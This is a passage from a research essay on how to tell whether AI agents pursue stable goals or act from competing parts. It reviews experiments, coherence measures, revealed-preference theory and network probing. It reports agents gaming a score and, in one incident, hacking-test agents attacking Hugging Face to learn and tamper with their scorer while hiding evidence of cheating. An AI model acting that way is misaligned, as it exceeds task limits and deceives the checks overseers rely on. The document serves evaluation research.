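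*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a related experiment with more recent models. The agents had to maximise profits for a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and they mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the actions of weaker agents that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. Agents can therefore pick up a change of goal from text in their context, which makes imitation a more credible explanation for the BioBlue failures but doesn't rule out other causes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats goal drift as a separate problem from accumulating errors, and notes that compressing an agent's context to save space can cause drift.

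### Agents that pursue a score

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pursued one measure at the expense of others. In the study, language-model agents ran experiments on Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks. This agent adjusted a system that sorts books into nested clusters. The main score was 0.5L₁ + 0.3L₂ + 0.2L₃, where each L is the average similarity of the books within a cluster at one of the top three levels.

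The agent found it could raise this score by making the clusters smaller. At the deeper levels, many clusters contained a single book, so the hierarchy was useless for browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. Even then, none of more than 150 experiments in 15 runs simultaneously met the targets for similarity, genre purity and cluster size.

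Chandran and colleagues call this problem metric fixation, because the agent never questioned whether the score was the right one. But they also conclude that the three targets conflict, in which case a perfectly balanced agent would have missed them too. The agent was told to raise the score and could not change how it was calculated. A badly chosen score can explain its behaviour, without any inner objective that differs from the one it was given.

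Their other system provides some evidence against single-mindedness. Its main agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was supposed to raise a score for how often the recommendations included a customer's next purchase. While working on something unrelated, it noticed that about 83% of the books had no representation in the system. It proposed a way to include them using only their text, which multiplied coverage by 5.8. Nobody had asked for this, and coverage trades off against that score.

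Researchers could test for an inner objective by changing the main score named in the instructions halfway through. An agent that follows instructions would switch to the new score, while one that had come to value the old score for its own sake would keep raising it whenever that didn't lower the new one. The test would have to allow for forgetting, because the clustering agent tried one failed setting at least six times despite a warning in its notes.

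In a more serious case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some of these tasks were impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

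Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives a similar account in a summary with the same title. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access to shared credentials and infrastructure. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many worked on ways to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer.

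These agents gave up other things, such as staying within the limits of their task, for a passing score. It is unknown whether there was anything they would not have given up, because nobody varied how much they had to sacrifice. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the other agents, which is unexpected for an agent that cares only about its own score. But METR notes that agents who took such risks sometimes believed that seeing a flag had already disqualified them, so they had little to lose. The evidence about motives is also limited, because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its actions, and METR had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

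The agents may have attacked because they had a stable objective of passing tests, or because training gave them a habit of persisting until some check succeeds. Those that joined an attack already under way may partly have imitated the others. Running the same model on the same impossible tasks, without messages from other agents, would show how much depends on imitation. To separate the first two explanations, experimenters could award full marks for reporting that a task is impossible. An agent pursuing the score would then submit a report, while an agent with a habit of persisting might keep attacking.

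### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models directly what they preferred, rather than inferring goals from behaviour as in the previous cases. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events or states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated each question and presented the options in both orders.

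They then fitted a utility to each outcome. To allow for inconsistent answers, each utility is a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict choices that were not used in the fitting, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

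The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed preference cycles, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

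None of this makes the models single-minded. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value a model places on N units of a good often fits a curve of the form a ln N + b well, so each additional unit adds less value. They used these curves to calculate what a model would trade for what, and report that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which is disturbing but still a trade-off.

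The curve has no upper limit, so an agent that followed it at every quantity and maximised expected utility would be fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. It would give up a certain ten units for a 1% chance of N units and a 99% chance of one unit, if N were greater than 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody has tested models' preferences over quantities near that size.

The main result holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes from four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. The paper then used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments and found a gap between the models' stated preferences and what motivates them.

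A stable inner objective should affect behaviour as well as answers to questionnaires, so this gap between the two is evidence against one. Imitation could also produce coherent answers, because the texts that models learn from contain broadly shared opinions about which outcomes are better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. A model with several parts, whose preferences are combined in a weighted sum, would also pass all these coherence tests.

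### Wording, order and context

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which prevented a preference for the first option from distorting the ranking. But if a model always picks the first option, averaging hides this and makes the model appear indifferent, because each outcome wins half the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also presents both orders, because earlier research found that the position of an option affects models' answers. It also cites findings that small changes to a prompt can alter models' judgements of moral dilemmas.

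*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences in *Utility Engineering* persisted through translation into seven languages and through changes to capitalisation, phrasing and option labels. Adding unrelated text before the question also made little difference. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that the context in which a model is deployed changes its preferences, so a model could answer very consistently in one role and rank the same options differently in another.

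This would fit parts that take turns in control, a single utility function that depends on the context, or a model that imitates whatever character suits the situation. One could distinguish a lasting goal from these by testing whether a model in one role will give something up to control what it does in another role.

The numbers a model assigns to options may be meaningful only as a ranking. If a model estimates that one flat is worth $1,300 a month to a tenant and another $1,200, it should also estimate that the tenant would need $100 a month to accept the second instead of the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models fail this kind of check. The models were judging on behalf of people who had described their preferences, so the failure may come from errors in estimating another person's values rather than from a conflict in the model's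 own.

Two other designs would test the fitted utilities more strictly. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has a model choose between a fixed statement and graded versions of another, both with and without reasoning first. If the model has a stable utility, its choice should switch at most once as the grade rises. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asks a model which of two general principles it prefers, using ten paraphrases of each question, and then gives it concrete situations in which each option matches one of the principles. If the model's answers change with the paraphrase, its preference is unstable. If its answers stay the same but its concrete choices differ from them, the model isn't following the preference it states.

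### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

An agent with a stable wrong objective should fail in similar ways each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models do. They gave the same task to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

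Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually require longer reasoning, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

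That still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer on attempts where it is already uncertain, which would make long reasoning a symptom of inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* also argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence more than a larger budget did. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, as expected for independent errors.

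The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an optimiser that steps towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the target before they learned to reach it reliably. However, they were trained only to predict the next step from a correct position. In the test they had to continue from their own earlier steps, so small errors could accumulate.

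A more basic objection to the measure itself is easiest to see with a question that has one correct answer and two wrong ones. The table shows error-incoherence for four patterns of answers, first with squared error and then with the logarithmic measure that Hägele and colleagues mainly use. The logarithmic figures use an approximation from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) for models that name a single answer.

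| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Squared error | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The model in the last row is nearly always right and always gives the same answer when it is wrong, yet it counts as almost completely incoherent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* shows that this happens with the logarithmic measure whenever the most common answer is correct, however rare the errors are. The paper also repeats the comparison of model sizes with four other measures. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but the other four measures were lower in the largest model of every family.

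A model that secretly pursued a wrong goal in 1% of its attempts would look the same as the one in the last row. The measure therefore cannot show that capable models are unlikely to pursue wrong goals, although Hägele and colleagues draw a conclusion of this kind. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that they switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. In the comments on that post, one of them agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The commenter also said that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and that the team had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are related.

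Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched the intended one. They expect bias to dominate when the two differ, as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The Hugging Face agents may be an example, since so many of them tried to defeat the same scorer.

Comparing errors within a single attempt could help to distinguish parts taking turns in control from ordinary error. Suppose a model answers two unrelated questions in each attempt and gets each wrong half the time. If the errors are independent, it will get both wrong in 25% of attempts. If one part controls half of the attempts and always answers wrongly, while another controls the rest and always answers correctly, the model will get both wrong in 50%. But a model that randomly chooses an approach at the start of each attempt could produce the same correlation, so finding one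 wouldn't show whether the approaches belong to parts with different goals.

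## What an agent's choices can reveal about its parts

An observer who can only watch an agent choose can check whether one fixed ranking of the options explains all its choices. Economists developed tests for this as part of revealed preference theory, which they use to infer what people prefer from what they pick. An agent reveals a preference for a over b if it picks a when it could have had b. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that the agent then never reveal a preference for b over a. The strong axiom also rules out longer cycles, such as a over b, b over c and c over a.

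*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) uses a condition called Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, which requires an agent that picks an option from a menu to also pick it from every smaller menu that still contains it. If an agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu, its choices fit a ranking if and only if they meet this condition. Few patterns of choice meet it. With four options, only 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns do.

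An agent that fails the test has no fixed utility function over the options on the observer's list. It doesn't necessarily have subagents, because the list may leave out something the agent cares about. In an example that Kalai and colleagues take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. According to the economist Amartya Sen, the diner learns something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. A diner with one steady preference for good food could therefore make both choices.

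Passing the test does not show that an agent has no parts. Suppose the parcel robot chooses the plan with the most deliveries, unless that plan would leave its charge below 20%, in which case it chooses the plan with the most charge. It has three possible plans:

| Plan | Deliveries | Charge left |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 30% |
| Q | 8 | 10% |
| R | 1 | 90% |

If only P and R are available, the robot picks P. If Q is available too, the robot picks R, because Q has the most deliveries but would drain the battery. These choices fail the test. Suppose instead that the robot chooses the plan with the most deliveries if that plan delivers more than three parcels, and otherwise the plan with the most charge. Two parts could still be taking turns, but a single ranking now fits the robot's choices. Plans with more than three deliveries come first, in order of deliveries, and the rest follow in order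 of charge.

### How many rankings explain the choices

When no single ranking fits an agent's choices, an observer can ask how many would be enough. Kalai and colleagues accept a set of rankings as an explanation if every choice is the best available option under at least one of them. They prove that n − 1 rankings are always enough for n options. The proof starts with any option b that the agent does not pick from the full menu, and gives each of the other n − 1 options a ranking with that option first and b second. If the agent picks something other than b, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice. If it picks b, the menu is not the full one, so some option x is missing, and b is the best available option in the ranking that starts with x.

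Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can explain falls towards zero. An explanation with n − 1 rankings would fit whatever the agent did, so it provides no evidence about the agent's parts. An explanation that used only two or three rankings to account for choices among many options would be much more informative.

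Three options are too few for this to help. Suppose an agent makes the four choices in this table:

| Menu | Agent's choice | Best under ranking a, b, c | Best under ranking c, a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a | a |
| b, c | b | b | c |
| a, c | c | a | c |
| a, b, c | a | a | c |

The two rankings together explain every choice, but the ranking a, b, c alone explains all but one, so the agent may have a single ranking and have made one mistake. Three subagents that vote could also produce this pattern. If their rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. With all three options available, they could arrive at a by voting first between b and c, then between the winner and a. Repeating the choice between a and c would help to identify a random mistake, but an agent with a systematic bias would pick c every time.

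The number of rankings needed to explain an agent's choices can also differ greatly from the number of parts it has. Kalai and colleagues consider an agent that always picks the second-best option under one fixed ranking, like a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy. With 10,000 options, explaining this agent's choices by their method takes 14 rankings. Explaining the choices of an agent that always picks the middle option on a scale from left to right takes more than 9,400. They suggest that a balance between two fixed, opposed motives may explain the second agent's choices better. Their method misses this explanation because it assumes that one ranking alone decides each choice.

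Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, consider models that combine the utilities of several "selves" into each choice. They show that even a researcher who knows exactly how the utilities combine can usually fit any pattern of choices by adding more selves. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, estimates that five selves are enough for each "mistake" in all but exceptional cases, under an additional assumption about the scale of the utilities. Ten selves could therefore explain almost any pattern with two mistakes. A theory that allows only two selves can be tested, but the researcher needs some reason other than the choices themselves for that limit.

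### The same behaviour from different goals

Even if an agent has only one goal, its behaviour may not reveal which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who sees the policy π knows only that p(R) = π. At least three simple pairs fit any policy:

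- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and R gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and R gives −1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
- The planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, and R is 0 everywhere.

A robot that delivers parcels might therefore value delivering them and choose well, value leaving them undelivered and choose the worst possible actions for that goal, or have no goal.

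Simplicity alone cannot identify the right pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs above needs only a few more lines of code than the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward function and the way the planner uses it also takes only a few lines, so any goal is about as simple as its opposite. These conclusions assume a programming language in which these operations are short.

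The paper, which is about inferring human preferences, argues less formally that the explanation people would recognise as correct is more complicated. That explanation would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has a smaller effect on what they will pay for wine.

Observing the agent in more situations does not resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. As long as the agent stays the same, the observer can use that policy to predict its behaviour without knowing its goal. The ambiguity affects predictions if the agent's planning improves. The robot that values deliveries would then make more of them, and the robot that values undelivered parcels would make fewer. The robot with no goal would have no planning to improve.

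Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as rational. With strong enough assumptions, experiments can identify an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists four such assumptions: the agent's situation is fully observable, the agent maximises its utility perfectly, it generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can design those environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

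### Lookup tables

A lookup table that lists a response to every possible history can reproduce any behaviour exactly, including a planner's, so behavioural tests alone cannot prove that an agent searches.

In practice, such a table would often be impossibly large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, far more than the number of parameters in any network. An agent that deals well with messages it has never seen must be using a more compact procedure, but that procedure could be a set of learned rules instead of a search. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its networks plays at a high level without the program's tree search, by reacting to the position on the board. It is still much easier to predict this network's moves by assuming that it wants to win than by working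 through its parameters.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this observation into a method. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or that it is an agent, which chooses actions to achieve a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

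M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_device is their probability averaged over a class of possible devices. The researcher has to supply the list of goals, the class of devices and a model of the environment. To allow for mistakes, the method assumes that each hypothetical agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, and it averages over values of ε.

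They tried this on paths through a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, but that still allowed about 10¹⁴ different fixed sets of reactions. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability under each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

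| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes target on the way, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents must keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

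For the straight path, the difference of about 6.9 makes an agent roughly 940 times as likely as a device. The fourth and fifth rows are the most relevant to composite agents. A researcher who considered only agents with one lasting goal would conclude that the system had no goal, although its behaviour fits a sequence of goals very well.

This method cannot distinguish one planner that changed its goal from two parts that took turns. It also misses any goal not on the list. It can classify a purely reactive system as an agent if a goal predicts the system's actions better than the available devices do.

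### Testing whether a system adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

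One of their examples is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse has a 70% chance of getting it by going right and a 30% chance by going left. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these chances reverse, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

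The method requires a list of variables and experiments that change how each one behaves. The system must have a chance to learn about each change. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Change how one variable behaves while holding the rest fixed, and record whether any other variable starts to behave differently. The mouse's choices, for example, change with the slipperiness of the ice and with the location of the cheese.
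2. Remove the effects of the changed variable on everything that depends on it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to slipperiness. Its position therefore mattered only as a means to the cheese.
3. Remove the effects of the mouse's own choice. If the mouse then stops adapting to the location of the cheese, it was adapting for the sake of the consequences.

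The resulting diagram shows which variables are decisions, which are goals and which belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally in every situation.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training stops, although the policy and its training process together are. A language model might qualify without further training if it can read about a change and respond to it. The definition does not require search, so a system that learns new reactions without planning could qualify. An inner optimiser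 could fail to qualify if it plans with a fixed and outdated model of the world.

The method can sometimes find separate parts. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a simple system with an actor and a critic, like the ones in the CoinRun agent, and count training as part of the system. The critic aims to predict the reward accurately, so it adapts when the effects of actions change. The actor aims only for a high rating from the critic, and changes only if the critic does. The method correctly identifies the two as agents with different goals.

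However, the researchers had listed the actor's choice and the critic's ratings as separate variables. With a shorter list of variables, the same system correctly appears as a single agent. To find subagents in a trained network this way, researchers would already need to know which internal quantities might belong to a subagent. The method also assumes that two decisions belong to different agents if they can be made independently. Kenton and colleagues adopt this simplification because no experiment of this kind could distinguish two agents from one agent making two unrelated decisions.

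### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/k))].

The sum covers all the agent's decisions, k is the number of actions available at each one, and E_π is the average over what the agent does. For a single decision, π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more often. The formula uses whichever β predicts the agent best, so an imperfect agent can still get a high score.

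Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score could be given a negative sign when an agent does worse than chance.

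If the goal is unknown, the researcher can choose some variables and look for the utility function over them with the highest score. The choice of variables can hide the fact that an agent is made of competing parts. Imagine a mouse with two parts, one that seeks cheese and one that avoids it, each in control half of the time. If the cheese is the only variable, the mouse scores 0, the same as an agent with no goal. Suppose the first part is in control when a light is on and the second when it is off. If the researcher includes the light, the score rises to 0.69, because a single utility function can reward getting the cheese in the light and avoiding it in the dark. The researcher would then see a strong pattern in the mouse's behaviour but no sign of two parts.

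A poor choice of variables can also make the score meaningless. If the variables include the agent's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The score can also change if the agent moves to a new environment.

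The score also cannot always distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. This makes it easier to notice that an agent has a long-term goal, but harder to tell what the goal is.

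The score was tested only in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the goal area lowered optimal agents' scores for the actual goal, because more policies could now achieve it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high. The agents went to the nearest part of the area, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted their behaviour better.

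*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness differently, by comparing a model's performance on a task with what its abilities would allow. In one task, the model builds a tower from blocks of different heights. It scores 1 if it does as well as its skill at measuring blocks allows, even if the tower is not the best possible, and 0 if it does no better than chance. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the results differed from plain performance and were similar across tasks. The measure requires a known task and separate tests of the relevant abilities. A low score shows that a model is not fully using its abilities on the task, but not whether another goal is responsible.

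### Experiments that narrow the candidates

Experimenters can learn more by choosing situations in which different aggregation rules lead to different behaviour. Suppose the parcel robot has one part that values deliveries and another that values battery charge, and the experimenter offers the robot extra charge for giving up one delivery.

| Experiment | Veto | Weighted sum | Lottery | Switching control |
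|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer more and more charge | Always refuses | Accepts above a certain amount | Accepts equally often whatever the amount | Accepts only while the battery part is in control |
| Charge the battery beforehand | Refuses as before | Gradually demands more charge per delivery | Accepts as often as before, until the battery part no longer wants charge | Starts refusing once the delivery part takes over |
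| Change the context but not the offer | No change | No change | No change | May change abruptly |
| Exchange what the robot has and what it is offered | Keeps what it has | Ends up with the same option | Picks each option as often as before | Ends up with the same option, if the same part is in control |
| Offer a binding commitment about later choices | Accepts only if neither part objects | Has no reason to pay for it | The part that wins the draw may pay to fix later choices | The part in control may pay to keep the other out |

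Each of these patterns has other possible explanations, so a single experiment is rarely enough. If the robot accepts an offer 30% of the time, it might be using a lottery in which the battery part has a 30% chance of deciding, or a weighted sum with some random error. The experimenter can distinguish the two by offering more charge. Under the lottery, the robot still accepts 30% of the time, while under the weighted sum, the rate climbs towards 100% unless the battery part's utility has a ceiling. If the robot refuses every offer, the experimenter can reverse the offer to tell a veto from a single-minded pursuit of deliveries.

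Charging the robot's battery before offering it a choice tests for satiation. If the battery part's utility is the natural logarithm of the charge, going from 20% to 30% adds about 0.41, and going from 80% to 90% adds about 0.12. Under a weighted sum, the robot would give up about 3.4 times as much other utility for the first increase as for the second. A single planner with the same total utility function would make the same trade-offs.

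An abrupt change at 20% charge suggests that control switches between parts, though a utility function with a steep drop at that point could also cause it. The robot's history can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the battery part takes control when the charge falls below 20% and keeps it until the charge reaches 90%. Then at 50%, the robot will make deliveries if its battery has been running down but keep charging if it has been filling up. No utility function that depends only on deliveries and the current charge fits both choices.

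The pizza example shows how to test for a veto. David and John won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, but a single maximiser that loses utility by swapping might behave the same way. An experimenter could add a bonus to the new pizza, worth the same to both of them, and find the smallest bonus that makes them swap. The last column shows a single maximiser that loses 1.5 units of utility when it swaps, and values anchovy 0.5 more than mushroom and pepperoni 0.5 more than anchovy.

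| Swap | Bonus David and John need | Bonus the single maximiser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for anchovy | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy for mushroom | 2 | 2 |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni for anchovy | 2 | 2 |
| Mushroom for pepperoni | 0 | 0.5 |

Only one set of values would lead a single maximiser to make the first four swaps, and the fifth swap doesn't fit those values. The experimenter therefore needs at least three options to rule out a fixed penalty for swapping.

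The most direct test of whether one part of the robot is trying to control another is to offer the robot a way to bind its later choices. If it declines, that is only weak evidence that it has no competing parts, because the parts may not look ahead, or the robot may recognise the test and behave differently.

Accepting the offer does not prove that an agent has competing parts either. Suppose an agent divides the value of each reward by 1 plus the number of days it has to wait. If it can have 10 units now or 20 in three days, it takes the 10, because the 20 are worth only 5 to it. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards are worth about 0.9 and 1.4, so it would give up some reward to commit itself to waiting for the larger one. *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an essay on human willpower, similarly explains self-control as a bargain between a person's choices at different times, without requiring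 brain centres with incompatible goals. To distinguish this kind of discounting from a switch in control between parts, an experimenter could keep the delays the same and change only the condition thought to trigger the switch, such as the robot's charge.

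## Finding search and planning inside a network

An agent's choices cannot prove that it searches, but researchers can look for search directly in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. They have done this most thoroughly for networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and less completely for a chess network and for language models.

### What a demonstration has to show

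*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) lists four recognisable parts of a search: a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for which possibilities to explore next, and a value function that picks the final plan. If the parcel robot searched for routes, its network would have to represent its position, where each corridor leads, which corridors to try first and how good each finished route is.

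Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out a procedure for finding such parts:

1. Guess which concepts a planner would use for the task, and train a probe to read each one from the activations.
2. Read out the plan repeatedly while the network computes, and see whether it grows, improves and changes when it runs into an obstacle.
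3. Change the plan inside the network, and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match.

A linear probe gives each possible answer k the score wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights learned from examples. It picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the parcel robot reacts only to the direction of the nearest socket. A probe might use that direction to predict where the robot will be in ten moves, even though the network never computes that position.

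The probe may also compute some of the information itself rather than reading it from the network. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random parameters, and see how much worse it does.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information. An experimenter can add wₖ to the activations, so that the probe reads answer k, and watch what the agent does. The experimenter can also set an activation to zero (ablation) or replace it with the value it had for a different input (activation patching). A successful intervention shows only that a representation affects behaviour. A network could represent a single route and follow it without comparing it with another, so evidence of search has to show that the network represents alternatives and chooses between them.

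### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this game without giving it a model of the environment or a planning algorithm. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Guez and colleagues judged the network's planning by its behaviour. It learned from relatively little data, coped with new puzzles and did better with extra time to compute. For example, showing it the first position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%. A good set of learned rules might have produced the same results without planning.

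Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They used probes to read these facts from the network's activations. The network's internal grid has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per square in each layer, so a probe for one square needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. These probes far outperformed probes that read the same facts from the board. Giving them the activations of neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

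Together, the probes' outputs form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandons a short route that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, the routes became steadily better predictions of what it did later.

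For the intervention, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after they added these weights, and after they added random vectors of similar size instead.

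| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
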